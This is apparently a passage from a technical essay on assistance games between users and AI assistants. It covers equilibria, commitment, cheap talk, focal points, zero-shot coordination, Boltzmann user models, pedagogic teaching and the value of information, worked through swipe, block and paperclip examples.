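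An optimal policy pair is always an equilibrium. Let V(u, a) be the expected common payoff when the user follows policy u and the assistant follows policy a, and let (u\*, a\*) be a pair that maximizes V. If the assistant had a better response a′ to u\*, then V(u\*, a′) would be greater than V(u\*, a\*), which is impossible because V(u\*, a\*) is the maximum. The same argument applies to the user. It also applies to each intent separately, because if users with one intent could gain by swiping differently, changing only their swipe would raise V.

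McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, applied this reasoning to elections. Some theorems show that voters with the same preferences but different information make good collective decisions if each votes sincerely. McLennan showed that such theorems automatically have versions for strategic voters. For assistance, the same reasoning means that if a scheme, however naive, yields a payoff of 7, some equilibrium yields at least 7.

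The converse fails because some improvements require both players to change at once. Suppose users swipe left whatever their intent, and the assistant ignores the swipes. If only the users adopt a code, the payoff stays the same because the assistant still ignores them. It also stays the same if only the assistant starts reading the swipes, since they don't reveal the users' intent. If both change to the same code, the payoff rises by 3.

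*On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) recounts that Radner proved in 1962 that a person-by-person optimal solution is also the team optimum for certain static teams with a smooth, strictly convex cost function. Similarly, a walker on a smooth hill with a single summit must be at the top if no step north, south, east or west leads up. In a static team, only chance determines what each member observes. The swipe game meets neither condition, because the assistant can only delete or archive, with nothing in between, and what it observes depends on what the user does.

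Much of the work on assistance games is about finding the team optimum. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, for example, take solving an assistance game to mean finding the pair of policies with the highest expected return. This is a stricter requirement than equilibrium, and it assumes that somebody can choose both policies.

### One side commits first

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses a best response. The leader picks the policy that gives it the highest payoff, given how the follower will respond.

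When the user and assistant share a payoff V, a Stackelberg equilibrium is a team optimum whichever of them leads. If the assistant leads with policy a, the user responds with the u that maximizes V(u, a). The assistant anticipates this response and chooses the a that makes the maximum largest, so the two reach the highest value of V over all pairs (u, a). *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* notes the same equivalence between the best equilibrium and each player's Stackelberg equilibrium.

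Suppose the designer builds the assistant to delete on a left swipe and archive on a right swipe, and tells users so. A user who wants deletion now gets 10 by swiping left and 4 by swiping right. A user who wants to keep the files gets 10 by swiping right and an average of −8 by swiping left. Both types of user do better by following this code, and the assistant gains nothing by departing from it.

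| Concept | Requirement | Pairs that meet it, out of 64 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Nash equilibrium, or person-by-person optimum | Neither player can gain by changing policy alone | 6 | 7 or 10 |
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | The same, with reasonable responses to unused swipes | 4 | 7 or 10 |
| Team optimum | No other pair pays more | 2 | 10 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | The leader chooses best, given the follower's best response | 2 | 10 |

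### Can restrictions on beliefs rule out silence?

In a *babbling equilibrium*, the receiver ignores every message. One always exists when messages don't directly affect payoffs, which economists call cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) uses the example of a firm, Rayco, that wants to give a worker, Sally, the job that suits her ability. Sally wants that job too, so she has no reason to lie. Even so, it is an equilibrium for her to make meaningless noises and for Rayco to ignore them. In another equilibrium, Sally says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low.

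Game theorists often eliminate implausible equilibria by restricting what a receiver may believe after an unexpected message. In the version where everyone swipes left, such a restriction would break the equilibrium if it forced the probability that the assistant assigns to "delete" after a right swipe below 1/2 or above 5/6. Below 1/2, the assistant would always archive after a right swipe, so users who wanted to keep their files would start swiping right. Above 5/6, it would always delete, so users who wanted deletion would start swiping right.

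But suppose each user tosses a coin to decide which way to swipe. Both swipes now occur, and Bayes' rule sets the belief at 0.7 after either of them, so the restriction on beliefs after unexpected swipes doesn't apply. The assistant still ignores the swipes, and the payoff is still 7. Chen and colleagues point out that, in general, when messages don't directly affect payoffs, any equilibrium outcome can come from an equilibrium in which senders use every message. Restrictions on beliefs after unused messages therefore can't eliminate any outcome.

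In 1993 Joseph Farrell proposed a different kind of restriction, neologism-proofness. It assumes that some unused message is always available and that the receiver understands its literal meaning. If exactly those senders for whom the message is true would gain from being believed, the receiver must believe it. Silence fails this test because a user who wants to keep the files would gain by saying so, getting 10 instead of 7, while a user who wants deletion would lose by saying the same thing, getting 4 instead of 7. The two codes pass because no user can get more than 10.

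Chen and colleagues object that neologism-proof equilibria often don't exist when the players' interests partly conflict, which matters less here because the interests don't conflict. *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2006) raises a problem that does apply to assistants, which is that the neologism-proofness test no longer works if the receiver hasn't committed to hearing only one message. A simpler problem is that the test needs a message the assistant already understands, and the swipes don't have meanings.

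Other proposals change the game slightly. Chen and colleagues add a few senders who always tell the truth, and show that this favours informative equilibria in their model. A few would not be enough in the folder example. Suppose users can type "delete" or "keep", and one in a hundred types honestly while the rest toss a coin. After "keep", the assistant's belief that the user wants "delete" falls only from 0.7 to about 0.696, so it still ignores the message. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* instead lets the sender waste a little money to make a point. This selects the most informative equilibrium in that paper's setting, but in the folder example both kinds of user gain the same 3 points from being understood, so wasting money would show that a user badly wants to say something without showing what.

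### Custom, obviousness and talk

Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium in Sally's case absurd, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. This argument is convincing for typed requests, but players who use swipes, menus or other signals without an agreed meaning need another way to arrive at a code.

Lewis's answer was precedent. If left has meant "delete" before, each player expects it to mean that again. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, measured how much such conventions convey in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other a limited number of hints. For each card played, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the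 cards in view. People failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted, while a program trained to take hints only literally failed 1.6 points less often. Convention doesn't explain the whole difference, since a partner who chooses to hint at playable cards also makes success more likely. But the people came from an online community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, and they did especially well with hints that pointed to a card other than the one described.

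Precedent explains why a code lasts, but it doesn't explain how two players without a code acquire one. It can also preserve a bad code. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines conventions as sets of policies that work well together, and notes that some may yield much higher payoffs than others. It also allows for adaptive policies that can follow different conventions with different partners. An adaptive assistant could learn a user's code by watching which actions the user reverses, but its first mistake might delete some of the user's files.

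Thomas Schelling suggested that people without a precedent look for a *focal point*, an option that stands out to both of them. Two friends who lose each other in New York, for example, may both think of the same landmark. A code for the swipes can also be a focal point, but it must be obvious enough for the assistant to rely on it. If the assistant gives probability q to the user having the same code in mind, and the user otherwise has the opposite one, trusting the swipes has an expected payoff of 10q + 0.4(1 − q). This exceeds the payoff of 7 from ignoring them only if q is above 0.6875, so an assistant that was 60 per cent sure of the code would do better to ignore the swipes.

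Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models in a very similar game. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off without losing points. The other, Bob, sees only the light. He can guess the animal, scoring 10 points if right and −10 if wrong, or decline to guess and score 0.5. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Any code for the light earns 10 points if both players use it, but partners who have not agreed on a code would do best to remove the wall and score a guaranteed 5.

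The models often relied on the light, and their average scores were well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that "on" usually means the cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code natural. Some programs written by the models matched the words in alphabetical order, which would give a different code in German, where "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat). GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it then removed the wall in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, mostly found the safe policy. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

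Focal points did work in another of their games, where the options were "A" and "C" on one side and "1" and "2" on the other. Programs written by different models nearly all matched A with 1 and C with 2. The cat-and-dog game shows that an assistant can find a code obvious when its partner finds the opposite one obvious, but no people took part, so it can't show how well users and assistants would coordinate. A designer would need to test a supposedly natural gesture on users before relying on it.

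Evolutionary arguments assume that players reach an equilibrium through repeated play rather than by reasoning their way to it. While the assistant ignores the swipes, users lose nothing by forming habits. If more than about 69 per cent of them happen to adopt the same code, the assistant does better by trusting the swipes, and the remaining users then have a reason to adopt that code too. According to Chen and colleagues, such arguments have limited force in their setting mainly because different types of sender want different equilibria. That problem doesn't arise here, because both kinds of user prefer either code to silence. But nothing pushes the habits towards 69 per cent, and users of two products may settle on opposite codes. A user who switches from one product to the other then starts with an expected payoff of 0.4.

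The players could also talk before they play. Farrell and Rabin report experiments in which players who could first announce their intentions coordinated more often, and more rounds of talk helped further. The evidence on using a common language to reveal private information was mixed. Players who share a language can agree beforehand on what a swipe means, but then the user could also just say "delete" instead of swiping. Talking first is worthwhile when one conversation settles the meaning of hundreds of later swipes.

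### Partners who have never met

Research on *zero-shot coordination* studies how independently built players should act together without prior agreement. The usual training method, self-play, adapts both policies to each other, so it tends to produce conventions that outsiders don't know. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine at random, so two players trained separately will usually pull different levers. Strangers should choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can both single out.

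The paper's method, *other-play*, finds such choices by training each policy with a partner whose actions and observations have been randomly renamed, using only renamings φ that leave the game unchanged. It searches for the pair of policies (u, a) with the highest average V(u, φ(a)) over all these renamings.

Swapping left and right in the swipe game changes nothing else, so under other-play the two players' codes match only half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 5.2. Ignoring the swipes yields 7.0 however they are labelled, so other-play selects that policy. This equilibrium is the best that strangers can do with only two interchangeable swipes, though Farrell and Rabin would call it absurd between people who share a language.

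A designer can raise the payoff above 7 by giving the user actions that aren't interchangeable. Suppose the user can handle the first file by hand, which reduces the payoff by 1, and leave the rest to the assistant. Deleting a file and archiving it have different effects, so no renaming can turn one into the other. The assistant can then copy what the user did, for a payoff of 9. This option has the same role as the 0.9 lever.

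Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, where the card colours are interchangeable. Players trained with a standard method averaged about 24 points out of 25 with the partner they had trained with, but only 2.5 with partners from separate training runs. Adding other-play raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.3, and the best version reached 22.1. Twenty people recruited from a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. This result is encouraging for play with human partners, though it comes from one card game and a small group.

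*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) formalizes zero-shot coordination as *label-free coordination*, in which players can agree on a learning method but have no common names for actions and observations. Treutlein and colleagues show that other-play isn't always optimal in this setting because it may have several best solutions that are incompatible with one another. For example, suppose two people each choose left or right, twice, and score whenever they match. If they match by luck the first time, "both stay" and "both switch" would each guarantee a second match. Renaming left and right doesn't change either rule, so other-play can't choose between them, and one player may stay while the other switches. Treutlein and colleagues prove that adding a shared way of breaking ties solves the label-free problem. They argue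 that this counts against the problem as formulated, because zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid such arbitrary agreements.

Differences in programming seem to be a smaller worry. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained other-play policies with 22 variants of the code and kept the 11 variants that produced competent players. In a single game, Yokai, pairs from the same variant averaged 4.89 and pairs from different variants averaged 4.85.

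Avoiding arbitrary codes may also leave the players with nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) raises this problem for cases where several objects look alike and proposes using what both players are attending to as the signal. Hayler and colleagues found a related drawback when they gave language models a shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. The models reliably removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game, but the instruction also made them keep taking the safe option in games that allowed partners to build a convention as they played.

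### Writing one policy of the two

Other-play is designed for a partner who was also designed to work with strangers. Users usually aren't such partners, and the company that makes the assistant doesn't choose their policy. It can choose the assistant's policy, a, and try to predict how users will respond. If r(a) is how users would behave with that assistant, the company should choose the a with the highest V(r(a), a).

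This is the Stackelberg problem with the assistant as leader, except that the users need not respond perfectly. If users behave the same way whatever the assistant does, the problem becomes finding a best response to a fixed user model, as in the work of Fern and colleagues. Hu and colleagues make the same point about people in general, noting that coordination would reduce to learning a best response if designers could predict what a person would do. The team optimum is then an upper limit for measuring the loss from imperfect responses. It isn't a safe target in itself, because it may depend on behaviour that no user would think of. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* deals with this by singling out more plausible users, such as those who take a thermometer reading of 37 degrees to mean 37 degrees rather than a coded message from the assistant.

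Whether the assistant should trust the swipes depends on how many users learn the code. Suppose a share k learn it from a label and the rest swipe at random. Trusting the swipes then gives a payoff of 10k + 5.2(1 − k), which is more than 7 if k is above 0.375. If half the users learn the code from a clear label, the payoff is 7.6, so the label would be worth having. If users already have a habit from other software, following it may be better still. With 80 per cent of users on the familiar code and 20 per cent on the opposite one, an assistant that adopts the familiar code gets 8.08.

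The order of commitment matters even though nobody's interests conflict. Suppose the company retrains the assistant every night to be the best response to the previous day's users. At first the users swipe at random, so the assistant learns to ignore their swipes. The users then have no reason to learn a code, and the payoff stays at 7. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium because each side is doing the best it can given what the other does. If the company fixes a code and announces it, it loses 1.8 points per request while nobody has learned the code and gains 3 per request once everybody has. Stackelberg equilibrium is the better guide for a designer because it includes the users' response to a new policy when valuing that policy.

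## How a user's actions reveal intent

A designer needs a model of users to predict how they will respond to an assistant, and the assistant needs one to infer their intent as it works. An action is evidence of intent only if users with different intents would take it with different probabilities. The email example used assumed probabilities of 0.1 for work and 0.6 for social news. For most tasks, nobody has measured these probabilities, so the assistant has to calculate them from what each action would be worth to a user with each intent.

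### From payoffs to probabilities

The usual calculation assumes a noisily rational user, who chooses better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes makes mistakes. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, use the most common version, the Boltzmann model. Let Q(a; θ) be the total payoff that a user with intent θ can expect after taking action a. The model is:

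probability of action a, given θ = exp(β × Q(a; θ)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × Q(a′; θ)) over every available action a′)

Here exp is the exponential function and β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, the user picks at random. As β grows, the user chooses the best action more reliably, and chooses equally often among actions that tie for best. The user's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between payoffs. The size of those differences matters, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β.

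The block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, in which the wide shape needs both new blocks at the side and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, gives a simple example. A user who wants the wide shape gains 2 points by starting at the side rather than on top. For a user who wants the tall shape, the two starts are equally good. If the assistant's belief in "wide" is 0.2 at first, the Boltzmann model and Bayes' rule give these results after the user puts a block at the side:

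| β | Chance of a side block if the user wants "wide" | Chance if the user wants "tall" | New belief in "wide" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

An assistant can learn more from a user's actions if it doesn't expect them to be perfect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated users who chose informative routes across a grid, and varied how close to optimal the assistant expected those routes to be. The assistant lost the least payoff at an intermediate setting. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, so many intents led to the same route that the user couldn't show it which one was right.

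The Boltzmann model is still in wide use. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies it to people who share control of a robot, with a payoff that rises as the robot approaches the person's goal and falls with the effort of steering. But the model treats every departure from the best action as a random slip. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann model isn't a model of learning or exploration, although a β that rises over time could imitate one.

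People also make mistakes for reasons an assistant could work out. *More Than Irrational* (2025) considers users with imperfect memory, who act sensibly on mistaken beliefs, and argues that an assistant should track those beliefs rather than just assume irrationality. This matters when the assistant knows the system better than the user does. Suppose a user deletes a folder, believing that a backup exists. If the assistant knows there is no backup and calculates Q from that knowledge, it will conclude that the user doesn't care about the files. It should calculate Q from what the user believes.

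### Paperclips and staples

So far the user has acted as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why a user who knows that the assistant is learning should act differently. The user wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number from 0 to 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The user knows θ, while the assistant initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The user first makes two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant sees them and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

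A user working alone would make two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if θ is above 1/2. Making one of each is worth 1 whatever θ is, so the user would consider it only at θ = 1/2, where all three choices tie.

The assistant needs only the average of its belief about θ, because the payoff is linear in θ. It should make 90 staples if the average is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. Suppose the assistant assumes that the user is working alone. If the user makes two staples, the assistant infers that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if the user makes two paperclips, and 50 of each if the user makes one of each.

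A user who anticipates this will compare the totals for both rounds:

| User makes | Assistant then makes | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is best when 51 is at least 92(1 − θ) and at least 92θ, so θ must be between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. If θ = 0.49, for instance, making one of each gives the user 0.02 less in the first round than making two staples, but the total rises from 46.92 to 51 because the assistant no longer makes 90 staples for somebody who values paperclips almost as much.

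The assistant has no reason to change its responses once users behave this way, so the two policies are best responses to each other. If the user chooses two staples, θ is now below 41/92 and averages about 0.22, so 90 staples is still the best response. If the user chooses one of each, θ averages 1/2, and 50 of each is best because it yields 50, while 90 of either item yields only 45.

The average improvement is small. Across all values of θ, the mean payoff is 69 if the user acts as if alone and about 69.27 in the equilibrium. Only about 11 per cent of users act differently, though some of them gain nearly 5 points. An assistant that knew θ from the start would raise the mean only to 69.28, so three possible signals remove almost all the loss from the assistant not knowing θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that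 help an assistant learn quickly, even when doing so lowers the immediate payoff.

### Teaching by doing

A *pedagogic* user chooses actions partly to teach the assistant. A *pragmatic* assistant expects this and interprets the actions accordingly. The term "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where listeners consider why a speaker chose certain words. A *literal* user acts as if alone, and a *literal* assistant assumes the user is doing so.

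Psychologists studied such teaching between people first. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, give the example of teaching somebody what an even number is. The lists "2, 2, 2" and "2, 18, 202" both consist of even numbers, but only the longer-ranging list rules out the idea that "even" just means 2. In their model, a teacher chooses a demonstration with a probability proportional to

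(the belief in the true intent that a literal observer would have after seeing it)^α

where a higher α means a more single-minded teacher.

Experiments with people recruited online tested the model. In one, participants moved across a grid to one of three goals, either for their own reward or to show a partner where the reward was. Those who were showing took the route that best distinguished their goal in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. In another experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and stepping on others lost points. Participants who were showing walked over several safe colours and often went back and forth between them. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing the task, yet they won about as many points. A standard inference program that did not assume anyone was teaching also recovered the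 true payoffs better from their routes than from those of the other group.

In an assistance game, users teach only when teaching raises the shared payoff, and the only goal of Fisac and colleagues' simulated users is to get a meal. The user's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which action the user would choose, so they solve for both together. With four possible recipes and β = 5, a teaching user and a pragmatic assistant made the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal user and assistant. With β = 1, where users made many mistakes, the figures were only 29 and 24 per cent. Each assistant had a correct model of its simulated user, a large advantage that a real assistant wouldn't have.

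Doing nothing is sometimes the most informative action. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) describe a user who wants either tomato soup or a sandwich. Both need meat and bread, so a literal user often begins with an ingredient that leaves the assistant unsure. In the optimal policy pair, a user who wants soup prepares tomatoes at once, and a user who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting would waste time for somebody cooking alone, but here the assistant can infer that the user wants a sandwich, because a user who wanted soup would have started with the tomatoes.

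### One round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work out how far the user (labeled H) and the assistant (labeled R) need to reason about each other before they understand each other.

| Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| H0 | A user who acts as if working alone |
| R1 | An assistant that assumes the user is H0 |
| H2 | A user who predicts how R1 would respond to each action |
| R3 | An assistant that assumes the user is H2 |

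H0, R1 and H2 choose noisily, by the Boltzmann rule, while R3 always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. A designer would build only R3, which simulates the other three to interpret a real user's actions.

Let b be the assistant's starting belief in "wide" in the block game. If H0 is perfectly rational, R1's belief in "wide" after a block at the side is:

b ÷ (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

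This is an upper bound, because mistakes by the user could only weaken the evidence. When b is below 1/3, the bound is below 1/2, so a user who wants the wide shape can't get it from R1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such an assistant incorrigible in the short term, since nothing the user can do in that turn will correct it.

Such a ceiling exists whenever every action that suits the user's real intent also suits another intent. If k actions are equally good for the real intent and m for the other one, R1's belief in the real intent can't rise above mb ÷ (mb + k(1 − b)). In the block game, k is 1 and m is 2. If the other intent allowed ten equally good first moves instead of two, R1 would infer the real intent whenever b was above 1/11, because a user with the other intent would rarely pick the same move by chance. If exactly the same actions suit both intents, R1 learns nothing from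 them.

H2 gets past the ceiling by taking R1's mistakes into account. Suppose b is 0.2 and R1 chooses with β = 1. If the user starts with a block at the side, R1 adds another at the side about 34 per cent of the time. If the user starts with a block on top, R1 is certain that the user wants the tall shape but still wrongly adds another on top 12 per cent of the time. A user who wants the tall shape can therefore expect 1.76 points from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side. A user who wants the wide shape can expect 0.68 from starting at the side and −0.24 from starting on top. The two kinds of user now prefer different first moves, and if they are rational enough, R3 can be certain of the intent after seeing either move.

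The argument holds only if R1 makes mistakes. If it made none, a user who wanted the tall shape would get 2 points from either start, a user who wanted the wide shape would get 0 from either, and neither would have a reason to signal. The incentive is also weak if R1 rarely errs. When R1's β is 5, a user who wants the tall shape gains only 0.07 points by starting on top instead of at the side, compared with 0.44 when it is 1. If the user's β is also 5, the formulas give R3 a belief in "wide" of 0.26 after a side block, which is lower than R1's 0.33. Setting R1's β back to 1 raises R3's belief to 0.71. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when b is below 1/3, the user's β has to grow exponentially with R1's for the signal to stay clear. They mostly set R1's β to 1, and a designer who used their method would have to choose that value carefully.

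In the block game, users give up nothing by teaching, since the tall shape needs a block on top anyway. A programmer who has to change two files in either order could do something similar by starting with the file that only this task involves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this *zero-cost* teaching, and their main theorem applies when a game meets two conditions:

- Every intent has at least one action that H2 would choose for that intent, and H2's best actions for different intents never overlap.
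- After any of those actions, the players can still earn as much as they would have if the assistant had known the intent from the start.

By the theorem, H2 and R3 then form an optimal equilibrium of the whole game as both players become perfectly rational. This is because the user's first action reveals the intent, and from then on the assistant does whatever a fully informed assistant would do. No pair of policies can earn more than a fully informed pair, so this one is optimal, and an optimal policy pair is always an equilibrium. Further levels of reasoning beyond one round of best responses, from R1 to H2 and from H2 to R3, would add nothing.

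These conditions exclude many games. The paperclips game fails both, because it has three signals for infinitely many values of θ, and a user with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to send the right one. The folder game with unlabelled swipes fails too. H0 has no reason to prefer either direction, so R1 learns nothing, H2 is just as indifferent, and R3 has nothing to interpret. The method can make an action's meaning clearer only if the action already has some meaning in the task. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) similarly argues that pragmatic-pedagogic methods in general may leave some intents indistinguishable, because they pick the most informative action for each intent separately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games where one action suits several intents to future work.

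### When the assistant wrongly assumes teaching

A pragmatic assistant can misread a user who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether that is worse than a literal assistant misreading a user who is. If V is the expected common payoff, they prove that in any common-payoff game:

V(teaching user, pragmatic assistant) ≥ V(teaching user, literal assistant) ≥ V(literal user, literal assistant) ≥ V(literal user, pragmatic assistant)

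Each inequality follows from a definition. The first holds because the pragmatic assistant is the best response to a teaching user. The second holds because a teaching user does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal user does. The third holds because the literal assistant is the best response to a literal user. The four payoffs calculated earlier for the block game, 2.0, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2, follow this ranking.

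So a literal assistant is safer than a pragmatic one when its assumption about the user is wrong, but which to build depends on how many users teach. In the block game, both assistants do the same thing when b is above 1/3, so the choice matters only when the user may want something the assistant considers unlikely. When b is below 1/3, the pragmatic assistant scores on average 2b points more than the literal one with a teaching user and 1 − 3b points fewer with a literal user. It does better overall if the share of users who teach is above (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). This threshold rises as the intent becomes rarer, from 14 per cent for b = 0.3 to 50 per cent for b = 0.2 and 78 per cent for b = 0.1.

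Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on the routes that people had taken in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. Each assistant had to work out which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous tiles a person had in mind. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal assistant did with people who were teaching. But the pragmatic assistant also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were teaching, although it had done clearly better in simulations with ideal teachers. The slight difference with real people was not statistically significant.

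One reason seems to be that people teach in different ways, and some don't teach at all. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the participants in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90 per cent the pragmatic assistant would still have been more accurate than the literal one. The participants must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

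Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic assistant a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's moves far better, but the assistant became no better at identifying what they wanted. They also prove that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring intents. In their example, one model matches the observed frequencies exactly but leaves the assistant undecided between two intents after a certain action. With a less accurate model, the assistant correctly favours the intent that more often lay behind that action. This happens because the assistant starts with equal beliefs in the two intents when one is in fact twice as common, and the less accurate model's error offsets that mistake. Designers rarely know the true frequencies of users' intents, so this could easily happen in practice. They should test how well a user model recovers intents as well as how well it predicts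 clicks.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant gives the user more control, and this argument doesn't depend on how accurate the assistant's user model is. It is a strong argument in the block game. With b below 1/3, even literal users who want the wide shape get it from a pragmatic assistant, because they would start at the side anyway. The only users who lose out are those who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side. They get the wrong shape, but they can avoid this next time by starting on top.

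The experiment that Milli and Dragan reused also gave participants no chance to learn this way. They were teaching another person and got no feedback on how anyone interpreted their routes. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, twelve people cooked with both a pragmatic and a literal program and saw what each one did. Ten preferred the pragmatic program, which was clearly more successful with five possible recipes but not with fewer. The experimenters had told participants which program was designed to interpret their actions as teaching, and most participants had a technical background, so this is weak evidence about ordinary users.

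The objection still holds where users can't learn from a mistake or where a single mistake does serious harm. An assistant that mistakes a careless click for a deliberate signal may delete files that nobody can restore, even if the user would click differently next time. The claim about control also depends on a game with two intents and two moves, in the limit of perfect rationality. When the players are only moderately rational, a pragmatic assistant can respond less to the user's move than a literal assistant does, as the calculation with β = 5 showed. A literal reading therefore seems the better default for actions that are hard to undo, and for new users until they have seen how the assistant responds.

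An assistant's success may depend more on whether the user tries to teach it than on how it interprets the user's actions. Malik and colleagues paired simulated users with four assistants, each with a different user model. With teaching users, three of the assistants made the right recipe at least 96 per cent of the time and the fourth about 75 per cent. With literal users, none did better than about 75 per cent. Milli and Dragan similarly suggest that designers might do better to make assistants easier to teach.

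Designers can also train the users. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) showed in simulation that demonstrations can all complete the task and still teach the robot badly. Varying the path, the grip or the timing between demonstrations lowered the robot's later success rate by 70 percentage points on average. Ten novices then practised with visual cues for all three, and ten others practised without them. Both groups later gave demonstrations without cues, and robots that learned from the trained group had a success rate 63 points higher at handling blocks. Two months later the advantage was still 24 points on a task with an obstacle and 39 points with unfamiliar fruit. The training took 90 practice demonstrations per person, which is reasonable for somebody who will operate a robot for years but too much for a user who just wants a folder cleared.

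## What the assistant should reveal about the system

Teaching moves information from the user to the assistant. Information also has to move the other way, because the assistant often knows facts about the system that would change what the user does. If communication itself doesn't lower the payoff, a theorem supports showing all available information to somebody who decides alone. The answer is less simple when an assistant and a user both act, even if they have the same payoff.

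### Free information for one decision-maker

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximizes expected payoff never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

In the folder example, checking for a backup raised the average payoff from 5.8 to 7, because the assistant could choose the better action in each case. In general, if f(a, e) is the probability of evidence e multiplied by the expected payoff of action a given e, then:

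sum over e of (max over a of f(a, e)) ≥ max over a of (sum over e of f(a, e))

The left side is the payoff from looking first, and the right side is the payoff from choosing blind. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has looked can still take the action they would have chosen blind. The difference, 1.2 in the folder example, is the value of information. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the evidence is.

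Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out the proof's assumptions. The decision-maker must revise beliefs by Bayes' rule, then choose the best action, and must expect to do both. Making an observation must also not change the facts being observed. Skyrms illustrates how this last condition can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it.

### Adding a second player

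Information can hurt in games because other players react to it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such reactions can reduce welfare. Neyman's *The positive value of information* (1991) objects that such examples compare the equilibria of two different games. If both situations are parts of one larger game, a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same can't end up worse off in equilibrium.

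A common payoff removes the problem more directly. Players can ignore extra information, so it can't lower the payoff of the optimal policy pair. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, prove more generally that when one outcome is best for everybody, that outcome is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, likewise rank ways of informing players by the highest payoff each makes possible. Neither result guarantees that the players will find the best equilibrium.

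In both papers, the players receive their information and then each act once, at the same time. But an assistant usually acts before its user, and its action can change what the user sees.

### When the best assistant hides something

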